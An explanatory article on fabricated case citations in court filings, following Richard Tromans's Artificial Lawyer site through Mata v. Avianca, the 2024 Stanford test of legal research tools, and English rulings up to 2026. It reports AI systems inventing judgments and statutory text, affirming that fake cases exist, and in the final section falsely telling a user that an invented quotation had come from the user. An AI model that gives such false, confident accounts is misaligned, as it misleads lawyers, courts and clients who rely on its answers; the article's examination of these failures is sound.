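# Richard Tromans and Artificial Lawyer on fabricated case citations in court filings

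## Artificial Lawyer and the first well-known case, Mata v. Avianca (2023)

Lawyers in England and the United States argue largely from earlier judgments, and the judge and the other side rely on the judgments cited in a court filing being real. Since 2023, courts have repeatedly received filings that cite nonexistent judgments because someone took the references from an AI system such as ChatGPT. Such a reference is called a fabricated citation and is a form of hallucination, the usual word for false AI output that appears as fact. A related fault is the misrepresented authority, a real case that a lawyer cites for something that is not in the judgment.

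Judges can penalise lawyers who sign filings that contain fabricated citations. People disagree about whether the tools and the companies that sell them are also partly to blame, and the legal technology press, which includes the London news site Artificial Lawyer, has a stake in the answer. Richard Tromans founded and edits the site, and writes most of it.

Tromans had been a journalist at the magazine Legal Week and a consultant at Jomati, which advises law firms on strategy, according to The Global Legal Post, a trade publication. Artificial Lawyer began in the summer of 2016. In an anniversary post on Artificial Lawyer (2023), Tromans recalled deciding that year that "this little blog thing" might deserve to be taken seriously. Its stated purpose is to change the business of law, according to its about page, so it has always been a campaigning site as well as a news site. Tromans also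 chairs the Legal Innovators conferences in London and California, which the events company Cosmonauts organises.

In Artificial Lawyer (2022), Tromans explained that he did everything from writing and editing to accounts and advertising sales, except for the "sponsored think pieces" that outsiders supply. He left room for a few consulting jobs and told vendors they could keep advertising while the news stopped. In April 2023 the site announced that Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, would join the California conference. In November 2023 it ran a sponsored article for LexisNexis, and in April 2024 it advertised a vendor's webinar on whether AI had replaced lawyers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both sell legal research tools that answer questions from the publisher's own database, so both stand to gain if fabricated citations convince lawyers that they need a better tool.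 None of this proves that an advertiser ever shaped an article, and the site labels its sponsored pieces, but these ties are relevant when Tromans gives an opinion on legal AI products.

### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on an enormous body of writing. Legal citations in that writing follow a rigid form: two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model that has learned this form can fill in every part with something plausible, without looking up the result. *False citations* (Aronsson-Storrier and Hart, 2024) attributes hallucinations to the model joining words by probability, with no human-like grasp of what is real. A speaker in the Institute for Justice's *Short Circuit 313 Transcript* (2024) said that the tool's purpose is to create an answer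 that looks right, and that the invented cases in Mata even followed the Bluebook, the American manual of citation style.

The best known of them is "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". The airline, the Eleventh Circuit (a federal appeals court) and volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, all exist. But in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel (2023), the judge in *Mata*, traced the reference to an unrelated decision of a different court and the docket number to a suit against the Attorney General. Two of the three judges named on the opinion sat on the Eleventh Circuit, and the third sat on the Fifth. Every part is nearly right, as one would expect from a system that has learned what such opinions look like.

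Asking the same model whether a case is real does not help, because the model generates its answer the same way it generated the citation. The conversation has already treated the case as real, so "yes" is a likely continuation whether or not the case exists. In Mata, ChatGPT replied that Varghese "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. A system that searches a database before answering is better able to confirm a case, but the evidence is the document it retrieves, and someone has to open it. Verification that matters to a court means finding each cited case in an authoritative source and reading it before filing.

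### From a serving cart to a $5,000 penalty

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and in January 2023 asked Judge Castel to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

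Mata's lawyer was Steven Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. Schwartz had about thirty years' experience, all of it in state courts by his own account, and could not appear in that federal district, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers Schwartz wrote. The firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its subscription to another service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz therefore used ChatGPT, a chatbot not built for legal research, which he took to be "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and the answer contained no cases. When he asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. LoDuca read the draft for style and grammar, looked up none of the cases, and signed it under penalty of perjury on 1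 March 2023.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Neither man withdrew the filing. Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several of them, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, when it was actually Schwartz who was away.

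On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, again written by Schwartz, with purported copies or excerpts of eight of the nine cases. ChatGPT had invented six of them: Varghese, Shaboon, Petersen, Martinez, Durden and Miller. LoDuca conceded in the affidavit that the ninth, Zicherman, could not be located, but did not explain how a case in the Federal Reporter could go missing. The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996, on a different question. The invented Varghese opinion opens as a claim over one man's death and turns into the complaint of another man, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Petersen confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as precedent.

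On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to show why the court should not impose a sanction, a penalty on a lawyer or party. Schwartz did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's warning. With the admission he filed phone screenshots in which he had asked the chatbot whether Varghese was real, and his wording strongly suggested that he had asked before citing the case to the court. On 6 June he said instead that he had asked only after the 4 May order, when he already suspected the answer. The popular version of Mata, in which a lawyer checked his citations but used ChatGPT to do so, depends on the first account. Castel took the contradiction as support for a finding of bad faith.

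On 22 June 2023, Castel made the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. In setting this light penalty, he accepted that their remorse was sincere, noted that they had no disciplinary record and had not acted for gain, and took into account the training the firm had already arranged and the publicity around the case.

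Castel punished the lawyers for what they did with the AI's output, not for using AI. His order opens by saying there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool", though he never ruled on whether ChatGPT was one. Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Because Castel had raised sanctions himself, he also had to find subjective bad faith, a higher bar than carelessness. He found it in LoDuca, who made no inquiry and lied about the vacation, and in Schwartz, who had searched for Varghese, failed to find it, and kept quiet. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" on its own would merely have been unreasonable, and that if the two had come clean in March or April "the record now would look quite different". Mata is therefore a less worrying precedent than its fame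 suggests for a lawyer who checks badly but admits it at once.

### What Artificial Lawyer published

No article on Mata by Tromans or his site has been found, from 2023 or later, though one may exist. A sabbatical explains the gap in 2023. Tromans announced it in November 2022, and Tromans (2023), in *Artificial Lawyer is on Sabbatical*, told readers to expect no news that year beyond conference announcements. The break began on 10 January 2023, and Tromans (2024), in *Artificial Lawyer is Back*, gave 10 April 2024 as the date for regular publishing to resume. The filing, the hearing and the order all fell within those fifteen months. In the anniversary post, which appeared six days after Castel's order, Tromans did not mention the case and dismissed the whole topic of generative AI with a joke about being on sabbatical. His silence is therefore not evidence of who he thought was at fault.

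The site touched on hallucination around that time. A week before the break, Artificial Lawyer ran a guest post by Jim Wagner of Lean Law Labs, who distinguished playing with generative AI from using it in legal products. Most of what Artificial Lawyer (2023) published in May was conference publicity, but two pieces went beyond that.

One was an interview with the law professor Dan Katz, which the site posted on 9 May, two weeks after LoDuca filed the fake opinions and two weeks before Schwartz confessed. According to the summary in Artificial Lawyer's *Generative AI + The Law (Part 2)* (2023), Katz was asked whether ChatGPT's hallucinations had "made a big mess" that everyone in the field now had to clean up. He replied that no system, including the law, has a zero error rate. He thought a single prompt would not be enough and users needed to work in a sequence of steps. Tromans added in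 brackets that the solution would be to build layers and correction loops into the process, perhaps through other software. He was proposing a change to the tools, and was writing about generative AI in general, not about court filings.

The other piece, Artificial Lawyer's *The End of Lawyers?* (2023), is a signed essay about jobs. Tromans supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI companies will solve many of their problems, including hallucination, but says law firms would still need partners because "someone has to take personal responsibility for the client's matter". So in the weeks before Mata became news, he had looked to software to correct errors and to a person to take responsibility, but he mentioned each only in passing, which is weak evidence of how he would judge Schwartz. On his return he promised a "Middle Way" that considered both the benefits and the dangers of AI. In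 *Artificial Lawyer's Richard Tromans*, an episode of the podcast The Geek in Review, he expected AI's effect on the legal sector to be significant but mostly benign.

### The lawyer or the tool

The simplest explanation of Mata is that the lawyers did not check their citations. The National Law Review's advice was to "cite check it before you file it". The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for that check, wherever an error came from. A tired trainee or an old textbook can also produce a bad citation, and the same check catches it. (The English High Court later drew the same comparison with a trainee's work in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*.) The check was also easy in Mata. Schwartz knew of free websites that display a decision when one types in its citation, and when he searched for Varghese he found nothing. Avianca's lawyers, and then the judge,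 also alerted him to the problem. The April affidavit still lacked candour, which a better chatbot would not have fixed.

But telling lawyers to check their citations has not worked very well. The programmer Simon Willison, who pieced the story together from the court file in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), suspected that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions on hallucinated material, which had reached 1,398 cases by May 2026. Without a denominator, the count can't give an error rate for lawyers who use AI, but it does show that a famous warning failed to end the problem. Heavier penalties have not ended it either. Smyth (2026), in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using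 AI?*, described a $110,000 sanction in Oregon over 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations.

At the hearing, Schwartz and LoDuca blamed ChatGPT for tricking them, as Neumeister (2023) reported in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*. This is a poor excuse, given what they knew by April, but a better explanation of what went wrong. A researcher whose database search finds no cases learns something from the empty result. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases to support a weak argument, it produced them, complete with judges and quotations, and when he asked whether they were real, it answered that they were. The usual signs of a mistake were absent. Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm over the fake cases mistakenly listed three of them in their own brief's table of authorities before noticing and correcting it.

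If people miss such errors even when they are on guard, better tools have to be part of the remedy. Chris Howard, an officer of the International Bar Association, argued in the association's *Technology* that the solution is "ringfenced AI research tools". Smyth, general counsel of LexisNexis, which sells such tools, also thinks the right question is which AI a lawyer can trust in court. One has to measure whether those tools deserve that trust, as Stanford researchers did in 2024. The charge of overselling doesn't fit Mata well, because nobody sold ChatGPT to Schwartz as a research service. He had heard of it from the press and his family. The charge is stronger against companies that market AI to lawyers.

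*AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, a Barrister Magazine article by a contributor who has read hundreds of such cases from outside the UK, doubts that any single explanation covers them. It lists misunderstanding of the tools, poor supervision, pressure to produce something authoritative and, at worst, deceit. Mata involved at least the first two, since Schwartz misunderstood the chatbot and LoDuca did not supervise him. It is a poor test of which cause mattered, because the unsuitable tool and the missing check occurred together and either one might have been enough to explain the filing. Separating them would require cases in which lawyers used a professional research tool and still got false answers, or in which a firm with ample money and written rules on checking filed fabricated citations anyway.

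## The 2024 Stanford test of legal research tools and the site's objections

When LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters began selling AI research tools in late 2023, their marketing was aimed at lawyers who had read about Mata. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said Westlaw's content and built-in checks let the company avoid hallucinations. Neither company published evidence. A group based mainly at Stanford University released the first systematic test of these claims in May 2024. Magesh, Surani and colleagues concluded in the final version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), that the companies had overstated their claims.

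Artificial Lawyer ran at least nine articles on the study or the argument it started, all between May and July 2024. They are the fullest evidence of the site's position on tools that give lawyers false answers.

### What the researchers counted

The products all use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a database for documents that look relevant to the question. It then gives them to a language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

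This should make invented cases rare, but it can't guarantee a correct answer. Most search systems match documents by similar wording, but a judgment's authority depends on which court gave it, when, and whether a later court overruled it. The model can also misinterpret the documents it is given. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Its answer was false even though it cited a real case, Luther v. Locke, an obscure decision by a different judge. The search had probably matched "Luther" and "judge".

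For the main test, the researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, to OpenAI's GPT-4 without a database.

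Graders decided whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether it was grounded, meaning that the cited sources supported it. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct. It is grounded if it cites Obergefell v. Hodges, the 2015 Supreme Court decision on that question, and "misgrounded" if it cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning. Incorrect or misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, while refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A fourth person, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

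| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Practical Law's 17% hallucination rate makes it look more reliable than it was, because it so often gave no usable answer. When the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, while Lexis+ AI was. Westlaw's long answers also gave it more chances to make an error, and one false statement was enough for an answer to fail.

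Most of the published examples are misrepresented authorities rather than invented ones, so these percentages should not be read as the rate at which the tools invent cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of its holding, and reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI recited a Missouri law against camping on state land from the judgment that struck it down. The tools did occasionally invent material. Westlaw's, for example, described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

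The figures are also old. By the time the results came out, LexisNexis had replaced the version tested. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, which is now several generations behind. A 2025 test by the law firm Linklaters found clear progress, but it covered general AI models, so its results can't update the table. The firm still advised against using those models for English-law advice without expert supervision, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI‘s ‘marked improvements’ on legal questions*.

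### The wrong product

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool and judged Thomson Reuters only by Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of guides and checklists and has no direct access to case law. In late May, an unsigned Artificial Lawyer article, *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis*, described this as using the wrong data.

The objection came from Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the US law firm Jackson Walker and co-founded a blog on legal technology. The researchers had publicised a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell, though she had joined the majority. Practical Law had accepted the false premise, but when Lambert put the question to Westlaw's tool, it corrected the error. The site also questioned the use of questions designed to mislead, and suggested Stanford was jumping to conclusions.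 It accepted that RAG is imperfect and left judgment of the LexisNexis results to people with more experience of case law research.

The site was right to criticize the choice of product. LawSites, an American legal technology blog, made the same criticism. It also pointed out that the study had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that RAG cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" without saying that he was talking about the Westlaw tool. But the researchers had a good reason for not testing that tool, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. After Stanford explained this, Artificial Lawyer softened its criticism in *The GenAI TR/Lexis Study* (2024), though it still assumed that the Westlaw tool would have done better.

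Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to its Westlaw tool. They ran the questions between 23 and 27 May and published the results on 30 May. The tool's hallucination rate was about double Practical Law's. Artificial Lawyer reported this that night in *Stanford HAI Tests Westlaw, But The GenAI Results Look Worse!* (2024). The headline is only half right, since Westlaw's tool attempted more questions than Practical Law and also gave about twice as many accurate answers.

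So the main objection was fair to the first version and does not survive the second. The journal article keeps Practical Law in the comparison but explains that its narrow library accounts for many of the refusals. The complaint about trick questions was weak from the start. The Ginsburg question was a trial run that never counted towards the results, and false premises made up only 11% of the questions that did. The tools were most accurate on that group, so removing it would have lowered their scores. (The graders were generous here, and gave credit for a refusal if the tool said it had found no relevant source.)

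Lambert still objected to Stanford's conduct. In 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024), he wrote that Thomson Reuters had not given the tool to any academic institution, and he suspected that Stanford had published early to pressure the company to act. He may be right, but that has no bearing on how Westlaw's tool performed once the researchers could use it.

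Thomson Reuters's better argument was that its own tests had found the tool about 90% accurate. In *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Artificial Lawyer compared this with Stanford's 42%, commented "Go figure", and promised to send the company more questions. It published the replies four days later in *Thomson Reuters* (2024). The company said it used hundreds of questions of the kind its customers ask, had two lawyers grade each answer, and considered how helpful the answer was overall. It said that errors often appeared alongside the right answer, and that it used the word "hallucination" only for fabrications, which it rarely saw.

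These differences could explain much of the gap between 42% and 90%. Stanford deliberately chose hard questions and does not offer its rate as an estimate for everyday use. Outsiders also could not check the 90% figure, since Thomson Reuters had not published its tests. More important for a lawyer about to file something, Thomson Reuters conceded Stanford's point that all these models hallucinate, even with RAG, and told customers to check the primary law.

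The exchange is also some evidence of the site's independence. Thomson Reuters had been a partner in the site's California conference, and the first article took the company's side on the choice of product. But after the company's first statement, the site pressed it on whether 90% was good enough and on how much of the tool came from Casetext, a start-up the company had bought for $650 million.

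LexisNexis based its defence on the word "linked". In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, explained that a hyperlink lets the user open the cited document, and that the lack of one means the system could not validate the citation. The promise is much narrower than it sounds, because a link shows that a document exists, but the document may still contradict the answer. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked every question to Brown v. Board of Education, the school segregation case, would meet the same standard. Lambert, who also criticised Stanford, told the site that vendors had over-promised.

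### Are lawyers any more accurate?

Some readers responded to the study by comparing AI to a paralegal, whose mistakes lawyers should expect and whose work they should check in full. Tromans rejected this in a signed Artificial Lawyer piece, *We Need To Talk About GenAI Accuracy* (2024). He argued that senior lawyers improve a draft while trusting its basic facts, just as an editor rewrites a junior reporter's article without repeating the interviews. Leaving senior lawyers to check everything was, he wrote, "not just reckless, it's unworkable". He singled out citations as facts "pure and simple", and thought an invented one that looks correct was worse than an ordinary mistake. He proposed shared accuracy benchmarks for vendors, and later that month the site supported an industry group that set out to build some.

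A week after his piece, the site published *GenAI Hallucinations?*, a guest post by an anonymous author who works in legal technology. It asked what the error rates should be compared with. The Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales requires firms to carry professional indemnity insurance, which shows that regulators expect lawyers to make mistakes. Larger firms pay about 1.5% of turnover for it. The author cautioned that this does not mean lawyers are right 98.5% of the time. Most errors never become claims, because a supervisor, the other side's lawyers or the client catches them, or nobody notices. The author argued that it is too early to dismiss the tools before anyone knows how accurate lawyers are and what clients will accept.

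The unsigned notes below the post are probably by Tromans. They are written on behalf of "this site" and refer to the previous week's piece, which fits his article of 17 June. They also repeat that article's warning that a firm would grind to a halt if seniors had to check every basic fact. The writer accepts part of the guest's case, agreeing that nobody keeps a record of lawyers' accuracy once they qualify, so if people are going to judge AI, it seems fair to judge lawyers too.

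That comparison works for some errors. Lawyers misread judgments, overlook that a later court has overruled them, and mistake one side's argument for the court's ruling. The Stanford graders found the research tools making the same mistakes, but without a human control group they could not say whether lawyers or the tools make more of them. The comparison works badly for fabricated cases, because a lawyer who misremembers a precedent does not normally write a fake judgment to support it. Doing so would be fraud, so there is no honest human error rate to compare with ChatGPT's.

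An invented case is easier to catch than a misrepresented one, because a search for it finds nothing. A search for a misrepresented case finds a real judgment, and only someone who reads it will notice the error. Magesh and colleagues call such errors potentially more dangerous than fabricated cases for this reason. If RAG mostly replaces invented cases with misread ones, there will be fewer scandals, but lawyers will need to check citations more carefully.

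The safeguard described in the guest post, review by the other side's lawyers, is also weaker in court. When they question a contract clause, someone fixes it, but they tell the judge when they can't find a case cited in a filing, which is how the fabricated citations in Mata came to light.

Human and machine errors can also compound. The notes describe a lawyer who makes one mistake, adds another from the AI and gets both past a senior colleague, and a luckier one who spots the AI's error. Suppose a tool answers one question in six falsely. A lawyer who catches nine out of ten false answers would miss about one in every sixty questions, while a lawyer who trusts the tool and catches only half would miss about one in every twelve. Stanford measured how often the tools gave false answers, but not how often lawyers caught them.

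Tycho Orton, an associate at the law firm CMS and a self-described tech-optimist, wrote a reply for the site that July, titled *Beyond Accuracy to Understanding*. He doubted that pointing to human error would persuade anyone, because people expect computers to be consistent. He also argued that people have a feel for the mistakes their colleagues make, which helps them spot those mistakes, while AI errors are harder to predict.

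Orton was more interested in the study's list of causes. Reasoning errors, where the tool found suitable documents but misread them, contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations but only 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor retrieval, at 47%. Orton and his colleagues had found that splitting a complicated question about a company's articles of association into simpler ones helped with reasoning errors. He thought it was harder to use prompts to correct for a tool that retrieves the wrong documents or relies on an overruled case. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one team's experience, and the Stanford researchers had to infer the causes because they couldn't see how the products worked internally.

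By April 2025 Tromans sounded more relaxed about checking. In Artificial Lawyer's *If We Achieve Legal AI Perfection* (2025), he described a law firm as "a pyramid of quality control" in which each level corrects the one below, and said this was why lawyers could tolerate imperfect AI. That fits poorly with "unworkable", although he still insisted that a citation must be objectively correct. He held the firm responsible for the final work and called its lawyers "blame sponges". He also wrote that generative AI can hallucinate "without proper RAG support", while with RAG it may give partial or misleading answers. This is a more favourable picture of RAG than the Stanford results, in which RAG tools made plainly false statements.

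### Specialist tools in two filings of 2025

Two months before that article, a federal judge in Wyoming had penalised lawyers in Wadsworth v. Walmart, a product liability case, who relied on their firm's own AI system. The firm, Morgan & Morgan, was the 42nd largest in the United States by number of lawyers. Rudwin Ayala had drafted motions in limine, which are requests for a judge to decide before trial what evidence the jury may hear. He uploaded them to the in-house platform, MX2.law, and told it to "add more case law", according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*. He said he had never used AI this way. Eight of the nine cases in the motions did not exist, and Ayala had checked none of those eight.

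LawSites' *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) reported that Judge Kelly Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. Rankin also fined a supervising lawyer and a local lawyer, who had also signed, $1,000 each. The lawyers had promptly withdrawn the motions and paid the other side's fees. Rankin held that the duty to check sources "remains unchanged" when lawyers use AI.

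Wadsworth shows that a law firm's name on a platform does not guarantee accurate citations, but it is a poor test of RAG because it is unclear whether MX2.law searched a database of real judgments. Eight of the nine cases cited were invented, which looks much more like a general-purpose chatbot generating text without a search than like anything in the Stanford results.

Flowz Digital v. Dalal, in a federal court in California, is a more direct test. Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a filing there contained one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones, and that the lawyers said they had used Lexis+ AI. When the judge demanded an explanation, they stressed that LexisNexis marketed the product as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". The court still fined them and referred them to the bar. But they had a point about the marketing, since a lawyer who reads that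 phrase quickly could easily think someone else has checked the citations.

Charlotin's short entry does not show whether the fabricated case carried a link, which determines whether LexisNexis broke its promise. If it did, the promise was false. If it did not, the product had marked the citation as one it could not validate, and the lawyers ignored the warning. The two misrepresented cases are no surprise after the Stanford study, and the promise never covered them. Also, only the lawyers say that Lexis+ AI was the source, and they had reason to blame a respected product rather than ChatGPT.

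The same doubt applies to similar cases. In United States v. Burke, a Florida lawyer had used both Westlaw's AI tools and a general OpenAI model, and either could have produced the 13 false quotations from case law in the motion. An Israeli lawyer blamed Takdin AI, an AI-enabled legal database, for at least eight citations that were fictitious or irrelevant. One was to a decision clearly marked as overturned by a higher court.

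Law360's *Calif. Atty Apologizes, Blames OpenCase For False Citations* describes a lawyer named Little, who drafted a brief with a general AI application and then used the legal tool OpenCase to improve it and check the citations. By his account, the earliest draft he still had contained none of the false authorities, which appeared only after OpenCase revised it. He chose OpenCase because he had learned the dangers of non-legal AI in an earlier case, and he had used it for several months without any trouble.

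## The English High Court's warning of 2025 and the cases after it

In several of the American cases, the only evidence of which product had invented a citation was the lawyer's own account. The English High Court faced the same uncertainty in June 2025, when a barrister denied using AI for research, and it ruled without deciding whether the barrister had done so.

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp, the President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson decided two unrelated cases that other judges had referred to them. They used the Hamid jurisdiction, the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce lawyers' duties to it, which is named after a 2012 case. That power applies to lawyers and not software companies, so the judges could criticise a chatbot but could not penalise the company that made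 it.

### A housing claim and an £89 million claim

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed a decision that he had no priority need. Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister (a trainee), drafted and signed the grounds of his claim. Five of the cases she cited did not exist. One of them, El Gendi v Camden, had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. Forey also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the Act says only that it "may" do so.

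The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the five cases, and wrote again two weeks later. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed Forey, replied in words she had drafted, calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain them. In April Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Forey had told him she dragged El Gendi into the document from a list of cases she kept. He answered that a list compiled through research could not contain a nonexistent case, but he could not determine whether she had used AI.

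By the time Forey came before Sharp and Johnson, she had deleted the list on the advice of a senior member of her chambers. She still denied using AI tools for research. The judges saw two possibilities, each of which would be a contempt of court. Either she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and was lying about it in a signed witness statement. The judges therefore didn't have to decide where the cases came from, but they passed quickly over a third possibility. Forey had said she may have relied on AI-generated summaries of search results without realising what they were, in which case her denial could have been honest. The judges noted that nobody had produced evidence for this and that her counsel did not directly argue it.

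In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and QNB Capital over a financing agreement. Of the 45 citations in his side's papers, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the passages quoted from them or had nothing to do with the point they were cited for. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, using public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it without checking. The judges called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had depended on his client for legal research.

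### The duty to check, and the penalties

Sharp wrote that freely available tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Lawyers who use them must check the results against an authoritative source before advising a client or going to court. She listed the government's database of legislation, the National Archives database of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, as it does to those who rely on a trainee's work or an internet search.

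The court found fault with both the tools and the lawyers, but the tools' weakness did not excuse the lawyers. Because the risks were "now well known", that weakness made the failure to check look worse. A tax tribunal had suggested that litigants could reduce the danger by, among other things, telling the tool not to answer when unsure. Sharp and Johnson did not think that instruction would materially help.

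They also criticised only free tools. They did not discuss whether products such as Lexis+ AI are reliable, and they listed legal publishers' databases as authoritative sources. A hurried lawyer could conclude that an AI answer from a legal publisher needs no further check, and the Stanford results show why that would be a mistake.

The judges also placed responsibility on heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators who had never seen the filings. They told these leaders to take "practical and effective measures" and warned that the court would ask whether they had done so in future hearings of this kind. The Bar Standards Board had published a warning about Mata in October 2023, and the solicitors' regulator and the Bar Council soon followed with their own, but the court concluded that publishing guidance was not enough. Lord Justice Birss, a Court of Appeal judge, put more emphasis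 on the individual. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI doesn't replace professional duty* reports that he told a panel discussion that lawyers should be "taking personal responsibility for what goes in your name".

A court can publicly criticise the lawyer, make them pay costs, throw out the case, refer them to a regulator or begin proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. In the worst cases it can involve the police, because deliberately putting false material before a court can amount to perverting the course of justice. One barrister went to prison for 12 months over a fake authority well before ChatGPT existed. According to the judgment, public criticism alone will rarely be enough, and the penalty depends partly on whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation.

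Neither case led to contempt proceedings. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, and Hussain was only careless. One of the fake decisions his side submitted to Mrs Justice Dias bore her own name, and Sharp observed that a deliberate deception of that kind was always going to fail.

Forey's conduct did meet the threshold, but the judges chose not to proceed. Some of the facts would have been hard to settle in a summary hearing, and proceedings against her alone could not have examined those who trained and supervised her. She said nobody had checked her written work, while her chambers denied that her supervision was inadequate. She was also very junior, had already faced public criticism and was under investigation by her regulator. The judges said their decision was not a precedent. They referred Forey, Hussain and the law centre's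 solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, to their regulators.

No Artificial Lawyer article on this ruling or any later English case has turned up, so it is unknown whether Tromans accepted the court's description of chatbots or worried that the warning would put lawyers off using AI. His earlier writing conflicts with the judgment in rejecting the comparison between AI and a junior colleague. The judges used much the same comparison to hold that whoever relies on the work must make sure it is accurate. Amadigwe's evidence supports Tromans's view that lawyers take the basic facts in a colleague's draft on trust. The law centre had never routinely checked barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to Amadigwe that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist.

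### Pinsent Masons's two letters

A year later the problem reached Pinsent Masons, a large commercial law firm. The firm had asked the High Court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement because he was changing firms. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his past work. In March 2026 the judge asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, described what happened next, using 59 pages of AI chat records that Pinsent Masons handed over.

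A junior solicitor, whom the judge called Lawyer A, put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. Its first answers relied on rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is about inspecting court files. When Lawyer A suggested rule 12.37, the program replied that paragraph 5 of that rule expressly covered release. Lawyer A then asked what two sections of the Insolvency Act said, and the program gave an account that only vaguely resembled them. When asked for the exact words of paragraph 5, it produced a provision with two lettered parts in convincing statutory style, but the real paragraph 5 concerns who may apply for a transfer.

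Below the invented text was a warning that the wording might be inexact, with advice to check it on legislation.gov.uk, the government's free website. Lawyer A asked again on 30 March, shortly before sending the reply to the court. This time the program failed to find the rule and generated the same advice, along with a false statement that the quotation had originally come from Lawyer A. The last warning appeared at 2.42pm, and Lawyer A sent the letter nine minutes later. The quotation marks had gone, but the invented text was still in italics after the words "which provides as follows".

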